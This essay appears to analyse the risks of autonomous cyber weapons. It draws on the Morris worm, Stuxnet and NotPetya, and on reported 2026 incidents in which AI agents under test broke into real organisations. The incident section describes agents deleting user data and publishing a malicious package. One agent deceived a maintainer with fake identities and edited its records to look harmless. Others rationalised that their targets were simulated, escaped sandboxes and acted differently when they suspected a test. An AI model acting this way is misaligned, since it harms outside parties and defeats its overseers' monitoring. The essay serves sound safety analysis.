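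The weapon itself may differ between the test and the attack. Vignard points out that if a system keeps learning after deployment, the tested version is no longer the one in use. Designers can prevent this by freezing what the system has learned, though this limits its ability to adapt. An AI model that detects a test and behaves differently because of it is harder to deal with. Kaur observes that the results of all the trials might then depend on a single decision by the model about how to behave when tested.

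Proof and testing can therefore rule out certain errors and make others very unlikely under known conditions. They cannot reliably show that a general-purpose agent will have a low error rate in a network its designers have never seen. They can come much closer for a narrow weapon aimed at equipment that the attacker has bought and rebuilt in a laboratory.

### Noticing an error and stopping it

An autonomous cyber weapon can act too fast for a person to step in and correct its errors. Caton puts the limit of human reaction at roughly 650 milliseconds, the time a chess grandmaster needs to see the danger in an opponent's move. Anything the software does faster than that follows from decisions its designers made in advance, including any biases they had. If they wrongly assumed that sudden heavy traffic always means an attack, nobody can correct the mistake in time when the traffic comes from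 an ordinary software update.

Most harm takes longer to develop, so an operator who misses an error in the first second may still catch it in the first hour, provided they recognise it. Vignard asks how operators could know that a weapon was working properly if they had lost contact with it. Operators who are still in contact may also misjudge what they see. People value AI partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, such as the move that experts called "non-human" when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An operator used to such surprises may see an agent enter an unexpected system and assume that this is a clever solution rather than an error.

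Tyugu suggested several emergency controls, including a backdoor for the operator and a mechanism that destroys the weapon if it receives no communication from its controllers for some time. Self-destruction seems like a complete solution, because it limits how long the weapon can be out of contact.

A rule that a weapon must delete itself when it loses its link to the operator fails where autonomy is most needed, because weapons sent into places with no link would delete themselves before they could act. Designers could use a fixed timer instead, but at ten actions a second, a one-hour timer still allows 36,000 actions. Deleting the weapon also doesn't restore the files it has erased or restart the machines it has shut down. And if the link is working but the operator hasn't noticed an error, the rule won't trigger. These controls are worth having because they shorten the time in which an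 error can do damage, but they don't ensure that someone will stop the weapon soon enough.

Heinl also considers Guarino's idea of requiring designers to put an identifying mark in an autonomous weapon's code. A mark could help investigators find out whose weapon caused the damage, but it would not prevent the damage, and Heinl doubts that malicious states and criminals would comply.

### Networks that soldiers and civilians share

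Armies and civilians often use the same cables, service providers and software, so an error in a cyber weapon can harm civilians unless it stays inside a sealed military network. Attackers also work through computers that belong to bystanders. When American authorities took down the criminal botnet Coreflood in 2011, they sent shutdown commands to infected computers, which required a court order. The lawyer Oona Hathaway, in NATO CCD COE's 2014 volume, warns that a state striking back at an attacker's network may harm people who share the network or whose computers the attacker has hijacked without their knowledge.

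Shared software adds to the danger even where systems share no cables. Caton recalls a warning from security researchers about letting one operating system dominate, and argues that large failures are more likely when a system's parts are alike and closely linked. A weapon that can damage a military computer through a flaw in common software can usually damage any civilian computer it reaches that has the same flaw.

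However, the premise that networks are joined is truer of some targets than others. Before an attack, planners can look for a target's connections, then choose a more isolated target or call the attack off. Fanelli and Conti published a method in 2012 for choosing cyber targets and limiting collateral damage. If the target is isolated and nobody outside depends on it, the premise is false and the argument fails for that attack. It is hard to be sure of this, because planners can only account for connections they have found, and they may miss something as simple as a technician's laptop. Their confidence should therefore depend on how well they know the target, and the less they know, the more they are likely to want an agent that can find its own way through the network.

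### People make mistakes too

A critic could accept all of this and still ask why software should have to meet a standard that people don't. Military hackers don't have to complete 30,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can prove mathematically that a colonel will follow orders. People misread both instructions and situations. *Cyber Friendly Fire* (2013) uses that term for cyber operations that unintentionally harm friendly or neutral forces. *Towards a Research Agenda for Cyber Friendly Fire* (2009), from the American national laboratory PNNL, lists stress, lack of sleep, poor awareness of the situation and inadequate training among the main reasons why soldiers have killed their own side. Software doesn't get tired, and it may be able to check a list of forbidden addresses before every one of a million commands.

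People have also come close to far worse errors. In *Exploring the Prudent Limits of Automated Cyber Attack*, another paper from the 2013 conference, Caton recounts how, on 25 January 1995, Russian forces mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible nuclear attack. Norway had twice told the Russian embassy about the launch, but the message never reached the right people. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones, and its flight looked like the start of a nuclear strike. President Yeltsin and a senior general had their nuclear briefcases activated, then apparently waited almost seven minutes until it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

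Both sides of the debate could use this story. The misreading was entirely human, but the Russian leaders also had a few minutes to doubt what they were seeing, and an automatic response might not have allowed for doubt. Caton concludes that automation could turn a bad situation into a catastrophe if an accident happened when tensions were already high.

A fair comparison between a human team and an autonomous agent must include the size of errors as well as their frequency. Suppose a human team makes a harmful mistake in one operation out of 100, and each mistake affects two outside computers. The average harm is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 computers per operation. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in only one operation out of 1,000, but each mistake affects 500 computers before anyone stops the agent. Its average is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, or 25 times the human team's, despite a tenth as many mistakes. If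 its designers could limit each mistake to ten computers, the average would fall to 0.01, half that of the human team, and the agent would be the safer choice on this measure.

Human fallibility is thus a strong reply to anyone who rejects autonomous weapons merely because they can err, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon errs less than people do. To show that, its designers would need figures for how often and how badly it errs in real operations, which unrepresentative tests can't supply. Armies also have much less experience of how AI agents fail than of how tired or frightened people do, although that could change.

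### What follows if the premises are true

If all five premises are true of a weapon, its designers cannot guarantee that it will act as they intended, or that civilians will be unaffected if it doesn't. They also cannot honestly give a low estimate of the risk based on proofs and laboratory tests alone.

It doesn't follow that harm is likely. The chance that an operation harms civilians through an error is the product of three probabilities:

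P(harm) = P(error) × P(not stopped in time, given an error) × P(reaches civilians, given an unstopped error)

If these probabilities are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, the chance of harm is 1 in 20,000. If they are 1 in 10, 9 in 10 and 1 in 2, the chance is about 1 in 22. Both sets fit the premises, which imply only that none of the three probabilities is zero and that designers cannot reliably show beforehand that the first is small. The formula also leaves out the severity of the harm, which could range from a printer that needs restarting to a hospital without power.

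Safeguards are still useful even if the argument is correct. A gatekeeper that enforces a list of addresses reduces the chance of an error, a timer makes the weapon more likely to stop in time, and an isolated target makes an error less likely to reach civilians. The premises alone don't establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable, lawful or lower than that of a human-run attack. They also don't excuse the designers, who know before launch that such accidents can happen, even if they can't predict a particular one. Tyugu recommended that designers put strict constraints on these weapons and test them carefully, while recognising that these measures will never be a guarantee.

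## What self-spreading malware shows about unintended harm

Worms had been running outside their makers' control for more than two decades when Tyugu gave the 2012 warning, so parts of the warning can be checked against real cases. A student wrote the Morris worm of 1988, which was not a weapon. Stuxnet, found in 2010, and NotPetya, released in 2017, were weapons that investigators attribute to states. All three did harm far from where they started, but for different reasons.

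### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet, which linked about 60,000 computers at the time. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

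Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris had the worm check each computer for an existing copy. But an administrator could keep the worm out by programming a computer to answer "yes" falsely to this check, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven when the answer was "yes". He also expected copies to disappear when computers were shut down, typically every week or two.

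He underestimated how often the check would take place. If the worm tries to enter an infected machine k times, the rule adds k/7 extra copies on average. Seven attempts between shutdowns would have added one copy, which hardly matters. But *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) records that a machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours. If every attempt had reached the check, the rule would have added about 32 copies overnight.

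Other flaws made the overload worse. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that the check often failed on slow machines because the copies ran out of time to identify each other. Extra copies slowed a machine down, which made the check more likely to fail and let in more copies, each of which attacked other computers. Even a copy due to quit spent some time guessing passwords first. Spafford describes the one-in-seven rule slightly differently from the court, saying that one copy in seven never looked for others, but he also considers the rule the likely main cause of the overload.

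Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traces the usual figure of 6,000 to someone applying MIT's estimated infection rate of 10% to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, so the losses were mainly computing and staff time. Experts told GAO that a slightly altered version could have erased files on every machine it entered.

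Morris tried to stop the worm, but he had given it no way to halt its spread. A friend at Harvard anonymously posted instructions for blocking it at 3:34 the next morning. The message took more than a day to get through because the worm had clogged the network and administrators had shut down important mail computers. Some sites had turned off their mail to protect themselves, so they couldn't receive the instructions.

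Spafford, writing before Morris had explained himself publicly, warned against assuming that Morris meant no harm and thought he might have intended to clog the Internet. The court's account is more convincing, since someone who wanted to crash computers would have had little reason to make the worm check them for existing copies. Morris's conviction still stood because prosecutors had to prove that he intended to break in, but not that he intended the damage.

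The worm did what Morris had written it to do, but he had misjudged the result. Software can cause this kind of unintended harm without being intelligent. The worm made neither of the errors that Tyugu later described, which were misreading orders and misreading situations.

### How Stuxnet spread

Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) describes the worm as part of an American operation code-named Olympic Games. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* explains that the computers used to program the plant's controllers were unlikely to have an Internet connection, so the worm had to reach them on its own through local networks and removable drives, carrying everything it needed for the sabotage.

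By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, and some 40,000 were elsewhere. The true total was probably higher, because the count included only machines that could contact the worm's control servers. Each copy also recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations.

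A version of Stuxnet from March 2010 caused 69% of the traced infections. The April version spread much less, although it was almost identical and the attackers launched it in the same organisation and two others. Symantec suggested that the March copy might have started in a department with laxer security, though the difference could also come from the small number of samples. If the first explanation is right, how far the weapon spread depended on one department's security, which its makers may not have known about.

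The worm's makers tried to limit its spread. It deleted itself from a removable drive after three infections, could spread over local networks but not directly across the Internet, and was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012. These limits slowed the worm but did not contain it, because infected organisations passed it to others they worked with.

There are conflicting accounts of how the worm escaped. Sanger's sources blamed a programming error that let it onto an engineer's computer at Natanz. When the engineer later went online, Sanger told Michigan Public (2012), the worm "did not detect that its environment had changed" and kept spreading. That would be a clear case of software misreading its situation. Symantec's records instead suggest that infections began in organisations near the target, and its dossier suggests that the attackers may have accepted wider infection to get in.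 *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) describes an earlier version that spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software that programs such controllers. The makers evidently decided later that the worm needed to spread more widely.

They most likely expected the worm to infect some bystanders in Iran but did not expect it to spread around the world. Sanger's article, as quoted in Hot Air's *Revealed* (2012), reports that President Obama let the attacks continue after the worm escaped, and that the last of the series temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running.

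### A method for confining the damage

Stuxnet's makers had much tighter control over where it would do physical damage than over where it would spread. Robert Fanelli of US Cyber Command and Gregory Conti of the US Military Academy took this as evidence that planners can direct cyber weapons at lawful targets. They were answering critics who thought networks were too complex and interconnected for anyone to confine an attack. Fanelli and Conti (2012) propose that planners list a weapon's likely effects and the controls on it, then judge whether the controls are precise enough given how severe those effects are.

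They sort effects into three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example from Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Direct effects on physical assets or human lives | Wrecked centrifuges |
| Secondary | Disruption of information systems on which physical assets depend | False readings sent to the plant's monitoring systems |
| Indirect | Effects on information alone, which reach the physical world only through people's decisions | Staff losing confidence in their equipment |

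Planners also record how long each effect lasts. Recovery from a permanent effect requires new hardware or very long repairs. A temporary effect requires ordinary recovery work, such as restoring files from a backup, and a transient one requires at most a restart.

Planners describe a target by where it is, what it is and whose it is, which Fanelli and Conti call geography, function and persona. Location alone is not enough, because one industrial controller may serve a humanitarian purpose while an identical one helps make munitions. Military and civilian users may even share a computer.

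Designers then turn these answers into control features, which are specific things the weapon checks before it acts, such as a machine's hardware, its software and settings, or the user accounts on it. Other controls let the operator start, stop or redirect the weapon, and others limit how long it runs and how far it copies itself. If the controls are too weak, planners can improve them, wait for better tools or find another way to achieve the objective. Fanelli and Conti would allow a cyber attack to cause no more collateral damage than a bombing raid.

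The Stuxnet worm began its sabotage only after it found a particular model of controller connected to at least 33 motor-speed devices from either of two manufacturers. Those devices also had to run at speeds typical of enrichment centrifuges for almost 13 days. The code did not check who owned the equipment, and the only geographical control was the attackers' choice of five Iranian networks for the launch.

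Fanelli and Conti concede that Stuxnet spread rather indiscriminately and was almost certain to reach machines that were not targets. On computers without the Siemens control software, however, it did nothing except try to spread. They conclude that the sabotage met the requirements of distinction and proportionality, with some acceptable risk to other enrichment plants. In their view, Stuxnet would have been a lawful weapon against its target in an armed conflict, though they leave aside whether anyone had the right to attack Iran. They suspect that the makers restrained the payload as much for secrecy as to protect bystanders.

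This is a good answer to anyone who thinks cyber effects can't be confined, but it understates the harm from Stuxnet's spread. Fanelli and Conti treat the infections as minor and temporary, whereas Symantec calls them collateral damage, and people had to clean 100,000 computers. Confining Stuxnet's effects also required knowledge of the target that few attackers have. Symantec thought the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment, and estimated that five to ten core developers might have spent six months on the work.

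A deeper weakness is that the method works only if planners list the right effects. Morris would have listed almost none, because he expected the worm to use very little computing time. The method requires less precise control over a program whose expected effects are slight, so planners using it might well have approved the worm.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, five years after Fanelli and Conti published their method, attackers released NotPetya, a destructive worm without Stuxnet's checks. They distributed it through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. NotPetya scrambled the data on each computer and displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no practical way to restore the data even if a victim paid. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian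 military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility.

NotPetya's main target was evidently Ukraine, but the worm also infected multinational companies with Ukrainian offices and spread through their internal networks to other countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The worm also disrupted the drug company Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. A White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion, though nobody has a complete account of the losses.

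There is some evidence that the attackers didn't intend all this. NotPetya spread mainly inside organisations' own networks, unlike the WannaCry worm of the previous month, which searched the whole Internet for victims. It also hit Russian companies that a Russian planner would presumably have wanted to spare, including the oil producer Rosneft.

There is stronger evidence that the attackers accepted wide harm in advance. Any foreign company that paid taxes in Ukraine might use M.E.Doc, so they must have expected to hit some of these companies, even if they may have underestimated the harm. The security firm ESET found that the attackers' backdoor in M.E.Doc collected the official registration number of each organisation using the program. The attackers could therefore often have identified the organisations they had reached, yet they let the worm destroy data regardless of who owned it.

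NotPetya is therefore weaker evidence for Tyugu's warning than the size of the damage suggests. Harm that attackers foresee and accept may still be unintended, but it doesn't show that their weapon was unpredictable. Fanelli and Conti's method would easily have ruled out NotPetya, because its effects were severe and often permanent, and the attackers had almost no control over whom they reached. The law's ban on indiscriminate weapons addresses the same lack of control.

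### From fixed rules to planning

All three worms followed rules that people had written. In the NATO workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar distinguish agents that respond to specified events with preset actions from agents that plan and learn. The worms were much closer to the first kind. Thomas and Drašar expected autonomous agents to introduce whole new classes of errors, and we cannot learn from past worms what those errors would be.

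That history is still good evidence about spread. Infection attempts pile up faster than people expect, and organisations connect their networks to those of partners and foreign offices. Any program that copies itself would meet these conditions, whether it follows a fixed rule or makes a plan. But none of the worms invented a new goal or method of attack, so they are not direct evidence that software would do so. Within two days of the Morris worm's release, teams at MIT and Berkeley had reconstructed its code and could read the faulty rule in it, but if an AI agent makes a bad plan, there may be no such rule to find.

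Three famous cases also cannot show how often self-spreading weapons go wrong, because researchers study the worms that escape and may never discover a well-contained one. The early version of Stuxnet that McDonald and colleagues analysed was circulating by November 2007, but security firms identified it only after finding its more aggressive successors.

The checks that restrained Stuxnet's payload are harder to build into an AI agent that plans its own actions. Stuxnet's makers knew how it would do its physical damage, so they could place a check directly before the sabotage. An agent told to disable the same plant might find many ways to do it, including some that its designers never considered and so couldn't guard with a check. The designers could give the agent a single damaging tool and have a separate program run Stuxnet's checks before each use, but the agent would then lose much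 of the flexibility that made it attractive.

Planning might also prevent some of the kinds of accidents that earlier malware caused. A capable agent could detect that its copies were overloading a computer, or that it was no longer inside the plant. It would then have to interpret that evidence correctly and choose to abandon its task.

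## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

In 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several AI agents came across signs that they had left their assigned exercise and were inside real organisations' computers. Most of them carried on. The agents were commercial models, not weapons, but unlike the worms, they planned their own attacks, and the testers kept detailed records of what they did and wrote.

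The usual test is a "capture-the-flag" exercise. Testers describe a fictional scenario and tell the agent to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. They often switch off the filters that stop the public from using a model for hacking, to find out the most it can do.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed in mid-July that an AI-driven attacker had broken into part of its systems. Beardslee explains in *Episode II* that the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one machine, collected login credentials there, and then moved into the company's internal clusters.

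On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had broken into real systems during a test. The models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that an agent also accessed four other public services during the same test.

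### Four intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. It found three intrusions within a day and a fourth in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The same outside partner had built all four exercises in which the intrusions occurred. Each prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, and none listed the systems it was allowed to attack. A configuration error had left an internet connection open.

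The exercise for Claude Opus 4.7 involved a fictional company with nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model attacked the real company. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model directed about 1,800 actions at the intended target before it found the real company's website. It then downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user account. It stopped only when it lost access.

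Claude Mythos 5 tried to win its exercise by publishing a malicious software package that the fictional company's computers would install. It published the package on PyPI, the real public library for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it took hundreds of actions to look for one, at one point trying to obtain money for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database.

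An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model looked for a replacement. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

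The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody noticed the intrusions until long after the runs had ended. The Opus 4.6 run took place in January, about seven months before Anthropic found it. The earliest of the others was in April. The organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't detected the intrusions either.

### A test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, but had not told them to avoid using the connection against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, by AISI's count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting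 incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

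The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. It admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

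Some incidents were much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and bypassing restrictions to reach paid data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an unusual case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On 18 July it sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it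 "unacceptable".

### Bad set-ups, misreadings and persistence

Anthropic believes that none of the four Claude intrusions would have happened if its partner's environment had been isolated as intended. The tests also gave the agents few acceptable ways to fail. One target had switched itself off, one command for giving up was broken, and in some of the British runs a mistake in the prompt suggested that no permitted solution existed. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to abandon the task, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. Any agent should have that option, which takes little effort to provide.

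Although a test's set-up determines what an agent can reach, it doesn't determine what the agent will try to do there. AISI notes that some agents went beyond their scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

Opus 4.7's main error was assuming that the company had agreed to take part, although it wrote that the website and its users were real. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run with small changes. In the unaltered version, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. Tyugu predicted this kind of error, and accurate information about the agent's limits largely corrected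 it.

Mythos 5 is more worrying because accurate information often didn't change what it did. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

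Anthropic also replayed the point where Mythos 5 settled on its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It avoided that route only when told outright that a server was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

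In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited that summary to add signs that the target, an open-source maintainer, was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

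Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when questioned, they said an attack would cause real harm, although the result depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. An agent's answers in an interview are therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a task, even if a commander questions a weapon before launch and it gives all the right answers.

The agent's own recent activity seems to be part of the explanation. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule in the original orders might influence the agent more than a later reminder, but an agent on a long mission will be thousands of actions past those orders.

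Even the internal model, which did stop, may have been lucky. Anthropic replayed its run from the moment it recognised the real company, and it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Suppose that each further stretch of ten actions gives it a separate 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance that it is still attacking after k stretches is then

0.945^k

which falls to about half after 12 stretches, or 120 actions, and to 6% after 500 actions. If its decisions are strongly linked, on the other hand, a model that carries on once may carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

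### Misaligned without hiding it

In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. After the replays, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when doing so could hurt someone.

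Neither fault requires a secret plan. In all four cases the agent worked alone and pursued only the flag, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. A model can be misaligned simply because it gives too little weight to harming outsiders while following its instructions. This use of "misaligned" seems right, since Opus 4.7's openness about deleting a company's user records did not leave that company any better off.

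The lack of concealment offers limited reassurance. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The monitor, too, had accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but some tests of its internal activity weakly suggested doubts that it never wrote down.

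The agent in the British case did deceive outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this "a severe form of dishonesty". Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI thinks it did so to finish the task.

### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

Later Claude models behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

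Anthropic also gave the models programming tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, the closed environment an agent works in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Training probably explains some of this. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released another version trained without these exercises, partly because its staff found that version more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

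However, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the more recent Claude models also suspect more often that someone is testing their alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some of their results because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust what it did there. A model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that doesn't. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model is suspicious, a its rate of overstepping in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The testers observe

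r = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model oversteps in 3% of test runs and suspects it is being tested in 95%. If suspicion makes no difference, the model also oversteps in 3% of the runs where it isn't suspicious. If it never oversteps when suspicious, all the oversteps come from the other 5% of runs, and its rate there is 0.03 ÷ 0.05, or 60%. Operators need to know the rate without suspicion, and a low overall rate is little help in estimating it when the model is nearly always suspicious.

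An agent that suspects a test may become more dangerous if it thinks nothing is real, or more careful if it thinks it is being judged. Whenever the newer models took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated exercise, they had first written that their surroundings were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which suspected a test of their alignment generally held back, and they think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 attacked less than earlier Claude models. Testers who know only that a model suspects a test therefore can't tell whether their results overstate or understate the danger.

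### What a stray agent could now break into

The Claude models got into real systems with basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, so an organisation with good security might have been fairly safe from them. Good security is less protection against an agent that can find new flaws itself, as OpenAI's models did to get out of their test environment.

In the British case, an alert maintainer stopped the worst attack. AISI warns that no technical barrier in place would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. An agent that attacks the wrong target does more harm when it is skilled enough to succeed.

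### From test agents to weapons

A military operator would tell a weapon that its targets were real. That would remove Mythos 5's most common justification, that its targets were simulated. It wouldn't have helped with Opus 4.7, which had identified the company as real, or with the early Opus 4.6, whose reasoning never described its surroundings as simulated. Both treated a third party's computers as part of the target. An agent ordered to attack an arms manufacturer could make the same mistake about a civilian firm with a similar name.

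A weapon should also have an explicit scope, which the Claude exercises lacked. The experiments suggest that this would help a great deal with some models and less with others, and that the benefit would shrink as a mission goes on. A separate program that limits the weapon to a list of approved addresses would be safer than relying on the model to stay in scope. AISI is now building tighter network controls into its own tests, and a military developer might well design them more carefully than a company testing a commercial product.

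Other civilian safeguards would be hard to transfer to weapons. The filters on Anthropic's public Fable 5 model would have blocked the company's three main incidents, but they are triggered by offensive hacking in general, which is the purpose of a cyber weapon. A more selective filter, built for Anthropic's coding tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suspects that the internal model's run looked like a normal exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow. A military monitor would have this problem constantly, because it would have to distinguish wrongful attacks from authorised ones that use the same methods.

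Outsiders would also learn much less about a weapon's errors than about these incidents. Anthropic had complete transcripts, but it began searching them only after another company's disclosure and took seven months to find one of its cases. It then published the results and agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate. A weapon that has lost contact may send back no transcript, and a state would often have reason to keep any it did receive secret.

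None of these tests gives a failure rate that planners could apply to a weapon. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but many of the other runs may have had no internet access. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had internet access and a hard task, and it went outside its scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. A weapon sent through foreign networks against a well-defended target would operate in conditions much closer to those in AISI's test.

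## Escalation between automated systems, and weapons that copy themselves

Stopping an agent in time limits the harm from its mistake, but the harm could keep growing if another country's software reacts to the mistake, or if the agent has copied itself onto computers that nobody can find. No state's AI agent is publicly known to have triggered such a reaction or copied itself in this way, so both worries are based on comparisons, experiments and guesses about what states will want.

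### How two sets of rules can run away

Two automated systems can produce a result that neither owner wanted even if both work perfectly. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, describes two booksellers on Amazon whose programs set their prices by looking at each other. Once a day, the first program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to undercut it slightly. A few hours later, the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, probably because its owner didn't have the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order. Each rule made commercial sense, but together they multiplied the price every day by

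0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A price that starts at $135 and rises about 27% a day takes 51 days to reach $23.7 million, the level at which the actual price peaked before someone noticed.

Now suppose that countries A and B each have a program that answers cyber attacks automatically. A's program disables one enemy machine for every machine A loses, and B's disables two. The exchange could go like this:

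1. A's program mistakes a harmless scan from B for an attack and disables the machine that sent it.
2. B's program detects the loss and disables two of A's machines.
3. A's program disables two of B's machines in return.
4. B's program disables four of A's.

B's tenth reply would disable 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machines. In general, if A's program disables *a* machines for each one A loses and B's disables *b*, every full round multiplies the damage by *a* × *b*. The exchange grows if this product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. An attack on a thousand machines could therefore happen without either government deciding to make it, because each approved only a rule for answering attacks.

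A real exchange would probably grow more slowly, because a program can disable only the machines it can break into. This limit matters less if the program can find new security flaws itself.

### The comparison with market crashes

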